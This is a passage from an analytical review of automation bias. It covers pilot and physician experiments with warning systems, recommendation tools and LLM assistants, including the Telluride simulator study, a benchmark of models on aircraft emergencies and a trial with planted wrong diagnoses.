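If the other indicators often miss fires, or all miss the same early fires, a rational pilot would shut the engine down even when they contradict the warning. The number of shutdowns therefore can't show how many pilots over-relied on the warning, because it includes any who checked the other indicators, saw nothing unusual and decided to be cautious, as well as those who never checked.

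A better test of over-reliance is whether the pilots read the engine instruments before they acted, since this takes only seconds. The evidence suggests that many did not look, or did not take in what they saw. A pilot who had noticed that the indicators showed no sign of fire, and shut the engine down as a precaution, would have had no reason to cite those indicators as proof of a fire. The questionnaire answers also suggest that the pilots were not being deliberately cautious, although it is easier to insist on a second sign of fire when no alarm is sounding. Pilots expect emergencies in simulators, so they may believe a fire warning there more readily than on a routine flight.

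Aviation Today describes a separate study that, unlike the false-fire test, had a comparison group. In it, 25% of pilots who used paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's state automatically. The equipment seems to have changed what crews did, whichever choice was better.

### Making pilots accountable

In the 1998 experiment, Mosier and colleagues varied how accountable pilots were for their performance, and this had no significant effect. If pilots skipped checks because they felt too little responsibility for the outcome, greater accountability should have helped.

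Mosier and colleagues found a difference only when they looked at how accountable the pilots said they felt. Pilots with an internal sense of accountability for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested accountability in two groups of participants, and their result also came from people who perceived themselves as accountable.

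These findings do not show that an airline can reduce errors by telling pilots they are accountable. The researchers noticed the pattern in the pilots' answers after the experiment, and conscientious pilots may feel more accountable and also check more. A captain is already responsible for the aircraft, so a researcher's instruction may add little.

### Students with and without an aid

The pilot experiment could not show how many problems the pilots missed because of the automation, since people also miss things when they work without it. Skitka therefore tested people on a simpler task with and without an aid, as described in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point.

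Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, silent on six and wrong on six.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 answered correctly | 71.9 answered correctly |
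| 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.4 missed | 0.2 missed |
| 6 for which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 3.9 wrong instructions followed | No instruction to follow |
| All 100 | 88.7 answered correctly | 83.7 answered correctly |

The students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while the students without it missed 3% of the same events. This is good evidence that the aid made people less watchful. It also improved their overall performance, because they gained about 11 correct responses when the aid was right and lost about six when it failed. If they had responded the same way to a less reliable aid, their gains and losses would have been equal when it was right about 80% of the time.

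The students followed almost two-thirds of the aid's wrong instructions, even though they thought its instructions were right only about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Blind faith therefore does not explain their errors. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. The students had only brief training and little at stake, so their error rates are a poor guide to how often a pilot would err, but the results do show that people can over-rely on an aid they underestimate.

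### A second person and a warning

Airliners have two pilots, and one might catch what the other misses. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this idea with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. They report that pairs were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the decision aid did not announce and to follow its wrong instructions.

The same experiment tested training and reminders. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions, and another that they must check them. A third learned that people tend to over-rely on such aids and how to avoid doing so. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

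| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid | 3.31 |
| How people over-rely on aids, and that you must check | 2.59 |

Only the training about over-reliance made a significant difference. It cut commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary training but did not reduce omission errors. This is plausible, because people can check a wrong instruction but have no cue to check for an event the aid fails to announce. The word "Verify" had no effect on commission errors, perhaps because it appeared beside both right and wrong instructions.

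The result for pairs is weaker evidence about airline crews. Only the student in the pilot's role could press the buttons, and the "co-pilot" had to work through 75 multiplication problems as well as monitor. Airline pilots, by contrast, train to divide their duties and challenge each other. A parallel NASA experiment used professional crews, and Skitka concludes from it that automation bias remains a problem in crews of two. But the experiment included no pilots flying alone, so it could not measure how much a second pilot helps.

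### Recommending an airport or helping the pilot assess it

A fire warning reports a single fact, whereas choosing where to land when a flight can't reach its destination means weighing weather, runways, fuel, hospitals and the airline's wishes. Often several airports would do. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested how different kinds of support affect this choice among 32 professional pilots from four German airlines. The pilots typically had about 2,500 flight hours, and all but two were first officers.

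Each pilot used one of four versions of a tablet system, so there were eight pilots per version.

- The basic version appeared only in an emergency. It showed a map and a table of nearby airports, with their weather, runways, flying time and the fuel that would remain on arrival.
- The recommending version also appeared only in an emergency, but it ranked the airports and marked up to three as its choices. Yellow and red showed where an airport barely met a criterion or failed it.
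- The continuous version was open throughout the flight and marked possible problems, such as a wet runway, before anything had gone wrong. In an emergency it adjusted the marks, so that a crosswind too weak to matter in normal flight might turn red after an engine failure. It never recommended an airport.
- The combined version gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

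Continuous support is meant to let pilots reason forwards from the situation to a choice, whereas a recommendation encourages them to start from an answer and look for objections to it. The system calculated its recommendations without machine learning, using a weighted score for each airport, but the score had so many criteria that a pilot could not easily tell why one airport ranked above another.

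The pilots faced three emergencies in a fixed order. In the first, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva, and the system sensibly recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, which 30 of the 32 pilots chose. The researchers wanted pilots to begin with good advice, as they usually would in practice.

In the second emergency, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The system recommended Casablanca. The researchers expected pilots to dislike this advice, because four other pilots they had consulted preferred Faro in Portugal or a return to Tenerife. But 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had only the basic table. The 14 pilots who would generally have preferred Faro chose Casablanca because it was about ten minutes closer. Even experts can misjudge which advice their colleagues will consider wrong, and without the group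 using the basic table, the researchers might have counted nearly everyone as over-relying on bad advice.

### The Hanover recommendation

The third emergency tested over-reliance. About an hour before landing, pilots learned that a power cut had closed Hamburg, their destination. The system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. But every other flight bound for Hamburg would also need somewhere to land, and in the real incident behind the scenario, Hanover ran out of room. The system did not consider traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that it considered only what was in its table, and any pilot who asked about traffic learned that Hanover was already filling up.

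The researchers made Hanover look more attractive by giving the other suitable airports slightly worse weather. Pilots who asked for the airline's preferences also heard that it favoured Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf. A pilot could therefore have chosen Hanover for reasons other than the recommendation, and only a comparison with the basic table can show the recommendation's effect.

| System | Chose Hanover | Rejected it because of traffic | Rejected it for other reasons |
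|---|---|---|---|
| Basic table | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Zhang and colleagues found the difference between one pilot in eight and six in eight statistically significant. If the system made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 2% of the time. If just one of the six pilots had chosen another airport, the figure would have been about 6%, above the usual 5% threshold for significance. The researchers estimate that recommendations made pilots six times as likely to choose Hanover, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.92 to 39 times.

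The table also shows that some pilots with the basic version avoided Hanover without noticing the problem. Two of them chose Berlin because it was closer. The researchers wanted to know whether support systems stop pilots from thinking about things the system leaves out, but the relevant gap was only five pilots against two. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. The study provides fair evidence that recommendations led pilots to a worse airport, and weaker evidence that they stopped pilots from thinking about traffic.

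The pilots' accounts make the second claim more plausible. Three of the eight pilots in the recommendation group set the recommendations aside and thought independently, including both pilots who considered traffic. One pilot who used the combined version described the temptation as "if it says so, then we'll take Hanover".

The evidence for continuous support over recommendations is even weaker. Six pilots chose Hanover with recommendations alone, compared with four with continuous support and three with both, but the groups are too small to show that the system caused these differences. By the same statistical test, if the type of support had no effect, a difference at least this large would still arise about 30% of the time for continuous support and 16% of the time for both.

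Continuous support could also mislead pilots. It marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin. Pilots with the basic table dismissed the wet runways in a few words or didn't mention them, but many of those who saw the red marks found them hard to ignore, even though they judged the runways safe. One said the colour had made him look at Hanover. A system can therefore influence a decision through what it highlights, even when it recommends nothing.

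### Speed

Recommendations might be worth some over-reliance if they saved time in an emergency. After the engine failure, pilots with the recommending version decided about 85 seconds sooner on average than those with the basic table, compared with about 99 seconds sooner for pilots with continuous support and 119 for those with both. The differences between these three groups were not significant. When Hamburg closed and there was no hurry, all four groups took about the same time to decide.

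Results from the medical emergency suggest why recommendations alone did not save more time. Pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, although with so few pilots the difference was not significant by the usual standard. Several pilots with continuous support had already planned to go to Casablanca in an urgent case, so the system's recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots who saw the recommendation without that preparation had to check it first.

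Preparation helped less when circumstances changed. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine, and by then the aircraft had moved, so they had to reassess their options. When Hamburg closed, they needed an airport convenient for the passengers, but they had mostly prepared for an urgent landing.

### How far the simulator results carry over

The pilots in the diversion study worked alone at a desktop simulator, without some of their usual tools. They had to name an airport but not fly there. On a real flight, a colleague might have mentioned traffic, and air traffic control might have turned the aircraft away from Hanover before the choice did any harm. In these respects the study probably overstates the danger. But the researchers asked pilots to think aloud and encouraged them to consider things the system did not show, which probably made them more careful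 than usual.

The pilots had also received only two acceptable recommendations before the bad one, while a system in daily use might give hundreds. The study does not show whether pilots would check more as they learned the system's limits or less as they got used to it being right.

### What one surprise reveals about one pilot

Both experiments with pilots measured how a group responded to one planted error of a particular kind. One event is far too little to show an airline which of its pilots over-rely. A pilot who follows the one piece of wrong advice might do so almost every time or very rarely. The 95% confidence interval for that pilot's rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. If virtually every pilot shuts down the engine, the test may reveal a serious problem with the warning system, but the airline can't use it to rank the pilots.

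Skitka's first student experiment suggests roughly how many events are needed to score an individual reliably. In that experiment, 23% of the students followed all six wrong instructions. About 8% would have done so if all the students had been equally likely to follow a wrong instruction, so some were consistently more inclined to follow the aid than others. Applied to the spread of the scores, Kuder–Richardson 21, a standard formula for test reliability, implies that lasting differences between students account for about 64% of the variation in their six-event scores, and luck for the rest. With one event, the share would fall to about 23%. It would take about 14 events to reach 80%, a common minimum for tests of individuals.

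An airline could not stage 14 false engine fires, because a pilot would start checking after the first one. The students' wrong instructions were minor and scattered among 94 other events, so they could recur without standing out. Planting small errors in routine work could give each pilot a more reliable score than staging one dramatic failure. But a pilot who catches small errors on a quiet flight may still act on a false fire warning without looking at the other instruments.

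## Language-model assistants in the cockpit

In the experiments with the false fire warning and the Hanover recommendation, the researchers chose the wrong advice themselves and showed it to every pilot in a group. Giving every pilot the same wrong advice is harder with an LLM, because pilots choose whether to ask it anything, word their own questions and may get different answers. In *A Pilot Study* (2025), Arnold, Robertson and colleagues gave pilots an LLM assistant in simulated flights based on real accidents. Most of the pilots did not consult it on the second flight. The two who did got a wrong answer about the wing flaps, and both crashed.

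### Two accidents at Telluride

The researchers recruited 23 volunteers from the local aviation community. The group had proportionally more private pilots and fewer airline pilots than the American pilot population, so most of the volunteers probably had less training than the professionals in the earlier experiments.

Each volunteer played a cargo pilot flying a fully loaded Beech G36, a light single-engine aircraft, out of Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado. The researchers set the temperature at 39°C, which made the air as thin as it normally is at about 14,000 feet and left the aircraft barely able to climb. Pilots could plan for as long as they liked, using the internet and the aircraft's 419-page handbook.

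The researchers randomly assigned each pilot to one of two assistants and did not reveal that one of them was there only for comparison.

- The comparison group had Claude 3 Opus, an LLM from early 2024, with retrieval-augmented generation. It could draw on manuals for the aircraft, instructional videos and information about the runways. Pilots could type or speak their questions. The researchers encouraged them to use the assistant but did not require it.
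- The other group had LISA, a system that compares readings from the aircraft with reports of past accidents and gives short spoken and written alerts without waiting for a question. For example, it warned one pilot about a dangerous runway and gave a reminder to set the flaps.

On the first flight, the engine produced less power than it should. The only sign was the tachometer, which showed 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of the usual 2,650 to 2,700. The right response was to abandon the take-off, and any pilot who tried to take off failed. The researchers then told each pilot what the problem was.

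On the second flight the engine worked normally, but the pilots faced several other traps. The wind favoured taking off to the east, where the runway slopes uphill and leads into a closed canyon. The handbook called for a flap setting that most pilots would not expect. After take-off, a pilot who pulled the nose up to climb faster would lose speed and could stall. Pilots had two attempts to reach 14,500 feet, high enough to clear the mountains.

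| Outcome | LLM assistant | LISA |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided the first accident | 0% | 80% |
| Completed the second flight | 36% | 100% |

The LLM group had 11 pilots, so four completed the second flight and seven crashed. Arnold and colleagues do not state the size of the LISA group, but 80% would fit eight pilots out of ten. With groups of those sizes, chance would produce such a large advantage for LISA on the first flight about once in 4,500 experiments. The researchers considered declining to fly in such conditions a safe choice, but they left out the pilots who did so. If an assistant persuaded anyone to stay on the ground, the results leave out its most useful advice.

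Unlike the LLM, LISA gave alerts unprompted, kept them short and received live readings from the aircraft, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered most. It also cannot show whether LISA's pilots relied on it appropriately, because they never received a wrong alert. They may have checked each alert or simply obeyed it, as the pilots in the 1990s obeyed the false fire warning. One new pilot under-relied on LISA, deliberately ignoring its advice and then blaming it for not preventing the accidents.

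### The pilots who did not ask

Nine of the 11 pilots in the LLM group did not consult the assistant on the second flight. Arnold and colleagues attribute this to frustration and lost trust after the first flight. Many pilots also disliked the length of its answers. The assistant could have done little to prevent the first accident, because it only answered questions, and a pilot who had not noticed the low engine speed had no reason to ask about it.

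Other explanations are possible. The pilots were flying a difficult aircraft by hand, which left them little attention for a conversation. They had also just learned the answer to the first scenario and may have felt better prepared for the second.

Not consulting an assistant is different from under-reliance, because these nine pilots received no advice to reject. Given the answers the other two received, some of the nine may have been better off without it. Five of the nine crashed, as did both pilots who asked, but the numbers are far too small to show that asking was harmful. If two of the 11 pilots had asked at random and the answers had made no difference, there would still have been a 38% chance that both were among the seven who crashed.

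The pilots' ratings do little to explain their behaviour. Some who gave the LLM a middling helpfulness score said they had hardly used it or had not wanted to offend the researchers.

### Advice that confirms a mistake

Flaps are wing panels that add lift and drag when extended. Most training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly extended, and most of the pilots assumed that the G36 did too. But the G36 handbook called for the flaps to be up in the conditions at Telluride. The two pilots who asked the LLM got a wrong answer that would have suited a typical training aircraft, even though the assistant could search manuals for the G36.

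The two pilots could have rejected this answer, because the correct setting was in the handbook and they had unlimited time to read it before the flight. Their mistake therefore fits the definition of over-reliance, although finding one setting in 419 pages is tedious. Arnold and colleagues do not report whether the pilots could still open the handbook when they asked the assistant.

Advice that agrees with a pilot's mistake can do harm without changing the pilot's answer. Suppose a pilot is 70% sure that the flaps should be slightly extended and asks an assistant that, in the pilot's view, answers such questions correctly 90% of the time. If it agrees, the pilot should now be about 95% sure:

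(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.95

This calculation assumes that the assistant is no more likely to make a mistake that the pilot has also made. But both may have learned the same rule of thumb from the same kinds of aircraft. Suppose that, when an aircraft is an exception to the rule, the assistant still gives the usual answer 60% of the time. Then its agreement should raise the pilot's confidence only to 78%:

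(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.78

The chance that the pilot is wrong is then 22%, nearly five times what the first calculation implied. Even a 5% chance would justify looking up a setting that could cause a crash if it were wrong. But the pilot asked because of a doubt, and once that doubt is gone, looking up the setting seems unnecessary.

An assistant that confirms a pilot's mistaken belief may make the pilot less likely to check it. Comparing answers before and after the advice misses this harm, so researchers would have to measure whether the pilot goes on to check. They could ask pilots in advance which setting they would use, select those who choose the wrong one, and have an assistant confirm that choice for half of them while the others get no answer. If fewer pilots in the first group then opened the handbook, the difference would be an estimate of the harm.

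### Why two crashes do not give a rate of over-reliance

Both pilots who received the wrong flap setting seem to have followed it. With only two cases, the 95% confidence interval for the proportion who follow it runs from 16% to 100%. Even this range is misleading, because the experiment was not designed to measure over-reliance.

The researchers gave every pilot an assistant, with good reason, because pilots without one would have known they were in the comparison group. But without an unaided group, the study can't show whether the two pilots who crashed would have done so anyway. They might have, since most pilots already had the wrong idea about the flaps. Arnold and colleagues state in their summary that the LLM "led directly" to the two crashes, but in their results they say that its answer contributed to them, which the evidence supports better. The nine pilots who ignored the LLM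 are the closest thing to an unaided group, but they chose to ignore it after a bad experience with it.

The researchers also did not plant the wrong answer. The LLM produced it, which shows that such errors can occur, but the researchers could not control who received it or whether that person already agreed with it. A pilot who asked about the runway instead might have received a true and useful answer.

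The main limitation was that too few pilots consulted the assistant. If two in every 11 pilots consulted it, researchers would need about 165 pilots to observe 30 who did. Even if all 30 received a wrong answer and half followed it, the estimated share of pilots who follow wrong answers would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Showing every pilot the same wrong answer at the same point in the flight would require far fewer pilots, but it would not measure how often pilots consult the assistant.

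### Assistants that receive flight data

The Telluride assistant could not warn anyone about the engine because it only responded to questions. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that can respond without being asked, using OpenAI's GPT-4o connected to a simulated Airbus A320neo. When the aircraft issues a warning or the pilot asks for help, the system collects flight data, active warnings, the weather and details of nearby airports. It then finds the ten most relevant passages in the aircraft's documents and sends everything to GPT-4o, which writes a short recommendation.

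Three professional pilots tried the assistant in two emergencies. In one, the fuel in the two wings became unbalanced, and the assistant identified a possible leak and listed airports where the pilot could land. In the other, two hydraulic pumps failed during an approach to Seattle, and the assistant recommended continuing the landing. Pilots who followed its instructions resolved the situations faster. Schlichting and colleagues caution that speed is not necessarily a measure of success. They also did not test the pilots with deliberately wrong advice, so pilots could have reached the same outcome whether or not they checked the advice carefully.

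The pilots also wanted the assistant to have more information about runway directions and official notices to pilots. Missing information can make a well-argued recommendation wrong, as missing traffic information did in the Hanover scenario. An assistant that appears automatically would advise pilots who would never have asked for help, so it might prevent more accidents than the Telluride assistant could, but it would also expose those pilots to its mistakes.

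The same Stanford laboratory has since helped to test an assistant in flight. *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Beach) describes a trial in which 24 pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25, a small business jet. The assistant ran on an iPad and used retrieval-augmented generation to search checklists and manuals. The pilots flew two scenarios, once with the assistant and once without it, so the researchers could measure its effect on workload, decisions and the diagnosis of confusing failures. The researchers were still analysing the results in January 2026, and no paper reporting them seems to have appeared since.

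Comparing each pilot's performance with and without the assistant removes differences in skill between groups, which is valuable with only 24 pilots. But a pilot who meets the same emergency twice knows the answer the second time, and if the emergencies differ, one may be harder. Researchers can balance these effects by varying the order and which emergencies each pilot handles with the assistant. It is unclear from the public accounts of the trial whether its researchers did this.

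The trial may also reveal little about over-reliance, because the team worked hard to prevent wrong answers, which was sensible for a system in a real aircraft. If an assistant is wrong once in 50 answers and each of 24 pilots asks one important question, there is a 62% chance that no pilot receives a wrong answer. Planting dangerous advice in flight would be reckless, and FlightGlobal reports that the team used the simulator for failures too dangerous to attempt in the air. Test pilots are also unusual users, because their job is to find faults in unfamiliar equipment.

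### What eye tracking can show about checking

In another recent trial, completed in October 2025, 21 commercial pilots tested AIR-DA, a digital assistant that Collins Aerospace and Boeing developed for JARVIS, a European research project. The German Aerospace Center ran the trial in a cockpit simulator, where each pilot faced three situations both with and without the assistant (DLR, 2025). AIR-DA helped them follow air traffic control instructions on the ground, make decisions in cruise and prepare to land. The researchers recorded the pilots' eye movements and decisions, and asked them about their trust in the system.

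AIR-DA may not be an LLM assistant. DLR attributes its functions to "various AI algorithms", and CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, refers only to "AI-based machine intelligence". The assistant follows the pilot's radio communication, but software can do this without an LLM that answers questions or writes advice. Unless a technical description identifies an LLM, the trial is best treated as evidence about digital assistants in general.

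*Human-AI Teaming* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the same project, lists over-reliance, complacency and automation bias as threats to safety. DLR was still evaluating the trial's data in November 2025, and no results on reliance appear to have been published since.

Eye tracking could provide evidence missing from the earlier experiments. At Telluride, for example, it could have separated pilots who never looked at the tachometer from those who looked but did not recognise the problem. If an assistant wrongly reports that the engine is ready for take-off while the tachometer shows 2,500 revolutions per minute, researchers can use the pilot's gaze and decision together to narrow down what happened.

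| Looked at the tachometer after the advice | Decision | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Takes off | Accepted the advice without checking the instrument |
| Yes | Takes off | Missed the low reading, did not know the normal range, or trusted the assistant over the instrument |
| Yes | Abandons the take-off | Probably checked the advice and caught the error |
| No | Abandons the take-off | Noticed another sign, remembered an earlier reading, or was cautious for a different reason |

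The second row shows the method's main weakness. A tracker records where the pilot's eyes point, but not what the pilot understood. It may also miss what the pilot notices without looking directly, such as a display moving at the edge of vision or an engine that sounds wrong. In the flap example, a perfect scan of the instruments would not have helped, because the evidence against the advice was in the handbook.

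Deciding how often a pilot should look at each instrument is also hard. *Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called FETA that compares a pilot's gaze with the habits of 16 experienced airline pilots. If the pilot goes unusually long without looking at the airspeed, for instance, FETA gives a spoken reminder to check it. Five professional pilots who tested FETA looked more at the instruments it monitored, but its effect on their flying was mixed, and in easier scenarios their speed control became slightly worse. The system also gave false alarms, because a pilot can safely look away from an instrument whose reading is steady. Later researchers reduced these alarms by combining gaze with flight data.

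If the pilots in the AIR-DA trial looked at their instruments less when they had the assistant, they might have become complacent and relied on it too much, or they might have found what they needed more quickly. Researchers could tell these apart by giving the pilots some wrong advice and checking whether those who looked less also missed more of the errors.

A pilot's own judgement of the assistant cannot replace such a test. *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance* (Ternus, 2026) compared more and less transparent versions of another AI advisory system. Greater transparency did not necessarily increase pilots' trust, but it seemed to help them assess whether their trust was appropriate. However, a pilot who judges an assistant well in general could still accept a particular wrong answer.

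### Mistakes that newer models still make

The LLM at Telluride dates from early 2024, and newer models are much more capable. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from around the middle of 2026 on emergencies in two light aircraft, a single-engine Cessna 172S and a twin-engine Piper PA-44. No human pilot took part. Each model acted as the crew member who monitors the aircraft's systems, reading instruments and setting switches in a simulated cockpit. To succeed, it had to reach every goal derived from the aircraft's handbook without breaking a safety rule.

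The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6% of attempts, and the weakest in 12.3%. Most of GPT-5.6-sol's failures were incomplete procedures, and it broke a safety rule in only 2.7% of attempts. In two-thirds of the failures across all 12 models, the model achieved the most important goals, such as restarting the engine, but left something else undone. If an assistant gave a pilot one of these incomplete procedures as advice, every step the pilot checked might be correct, and the pilot would have to notice what was missing to find the error.

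The models were also inconsistent, so one successful trial of an assistant is weak evidence that its next answer to the same question will be complete. Each model attempted all 73 tasks three times, and GPT-5.6-sol succeeded all three times on 53.4% of them. A pilot who saw it complete an emergency procedure perfectly once would have about a 26% chance of seeing it fail at least once in the next two attempts. In 22 of the 25 cases where it omitted a required step, it carried out that step in another attempt at the same task.

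Electrical fires in the Cessna were especially difficult. Nine of the 12 models failed every attempt, and GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 46.7% of its attempts. In one attempt, deepseek-v4-pro left the standby battery on, so the fire did not go out. The warning panel still showed the fire each of the five times the model checked it, but the model opened the cabin vents and restored electrical power, which the handbook allows only once the fire is out.

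Yuan and colleagues did not give the models the handbooks' emergency procedures, so an assistant that could search them should do better. But retrieval does not guarantee a correct answer, as the flap answer at Telluride showed. Yuan and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of four models and found several mistaken reasons shared by at least three of them.

| Emergency | What models did and why | What the handbook requires |
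|---|---|---|
| Electrical fire in the Cessna | Opened the vents to clear the smoke | Keep outside air out until the fire is extinguished |
| Excessive voltage in the Cessna | Left the first set of avionics on for navigation and communication | Switch it off to reduce the electrical load |
| Engine fire in the Piper | Closed the engine's cooling flap to starve the fire of air | Open the cooling flap |
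| Propeller turning too fast in the Piper | Shut down the engine because the speed control seemed to have failed | Keep the engine running and limit its speed with the throttle |

These errors declined less than others as models improved. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 40% of its attempts at the 20 tasks from the emergencies in the table, but in 80% of its attempts at 20 other tasks. The weakest models had similar success rates on both sets.

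Each of the reasons would sound sensible to someone with a general knowledge of aircraft, just as extending the flaps at Telluride did. A pilot who has mostly flown other types might already believe the same thing, and a second LLM could well give the same answer. Errors like these would make good planted advice for a simulator experiment, because researchers know that models make them and can look up the right response in the handbook.

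## Physicians given wrong diagnoses by a language model

The cockpit studies could not show how often experts follow a wrong answer from an LLM, because the researchers did not control who received one. Medical researchers have controlled this in randomised trials with qualified physicians. Diagnosis suits such trials because researchers can describe a patient on paper, agree on the right answer beforehand and give wrong advice without putting anyone in danger.

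### Three planted errors in six cases

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial held in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. They could consult conventional reference sources and an optional recommendation from ChatGPT-4o.

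Half the physicians had access to ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to a copy of the trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able to identify them. The physicians could also check other sources, so following the errors fits the definition of over-reliance. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

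The scoring rewarded reasoning as well as the final answer. Under the preregistered plan, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), each physician listed three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against them, chose the most likely, and proposed up to three next steps. A plausible diagnosis earned one point. The evidence, the final choice and each next step earned up to two points, with one for a partly correct answer. If evidence for and against each diagnosis was scored separately, a case was worth up to 23 points, only two of them for the final choice. Wrong advice could therefore lower a physician's score even when the final diagnosis was right. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from.

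| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

Scores also varied more among the physicians who received errors, with a standard deviation of 30.5 points, compared with 19.7 among those who did not. One would expect this if the errors ruined some answers and did not affect others.

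### How much harm the errors did

Both differences are averages over six cases, but the advice contained errors in only three. If the errors did not affect the other three cases, the differences in the cases with wrong advice were twice as large, about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the top diagnosis. The errors could also mislead only physicians who read them. If 70% of the physicians read the advice in those three cases, the difference in top diagnosis among them was about 52 points, or 41 using the unadjusted averages.

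Over-reliance accounts for only part of this difference, because the comparison group had right advice in the same three cases. The difference therefore includes both the harm from wrong advice and the loss of help from right advice. Suppose that physicians would choose the right diagnosis 75% of the time without ChatGPT, 90% with right advice and 53% with wrong advice. Then 15 of the 37 points would come from missing the right advice and 22 from receiving wrong advice. A third group without ChatGPT would have shown how often physicians solve these cases without help, replacing the invented 75% with a measurement.

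Other trials give little idea of how much help was missing. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), access to an LLM did not significantly improve the reasoning of 50 physicians, which would suggest that little was missing. But *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites more recent work in which LLMs seemed to help more when physicians also had AI-literacy training, as all of Qazi's physicians did.

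### Whether a colleague's mistake would do the same

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source harms reasoning. An out-of-date textbook or a confident colleague might mislead a physician just as easily. If so, the trial measured how bad advice affects physicians, and calling the result automation bias overstates the machine's role.

A direct test would give physicians identically worded wrong advice and randomly attribute it to a colleague, a textbook or an LLM. A fourth group would get no advice, to show how many mistakes physicians make anyway. If the advice caused equally many extra mistakes under all three attributions, hospitals would need better habits for checking advice in general. If it caused more when attributed to an LLM than to a colleague, physicians would be trusting the LLM too much, and training about LLMs in particular would make more sense.

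Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, ran a similar test before physicians had LLMs. They showed eight chest X-rays, each with diagnostic advice, to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The advice was wrong for two of the X-rays. Both groups of physicians were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, and the supposed source made no significant difference to their accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but this did not make them significantly better at resisting it when it was wrong.

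These results support the objection but are too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference between the two labels. They also do not cover the textbook or the LLM.

Advice without an argument can also do great harm. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Each suggestion was only a category on the standard scale for mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

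| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

As in Qazi's trial, the drops are measured against performance with correct advice, so they overstate the harm. But they show that advice can mislead experts without fluent prose, and that long experience protects them only partly.

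Even if one wrong answer from an LLM does no more harm than one from a colleague, the total harm could be greater because an LLM will answer every question at any hour, while a colleague is often busy. Using identical wording for advice from both sources would also remove whatever makes an LLM's own writing persuasive. To find out whether the phrasing matters, researchers would need to compare advice worded as a colleague would word it with advice worded as an LLM would.

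Gaube and colleagues also report that 28% of the radiologists were "susceptible", meaning that they gave a wrong diagnosis in both cases with wrong advice, while another 28% were right in both. Chance would produce most of this split. Radiologists were wrong in about half of these cases overall, and if each had the same 50% chance of error, 25% would be wrong twice and 25% right twice. Two cases, like the single false engine fire, are too few to identify the people who over-rely.

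### What the trial shows about training

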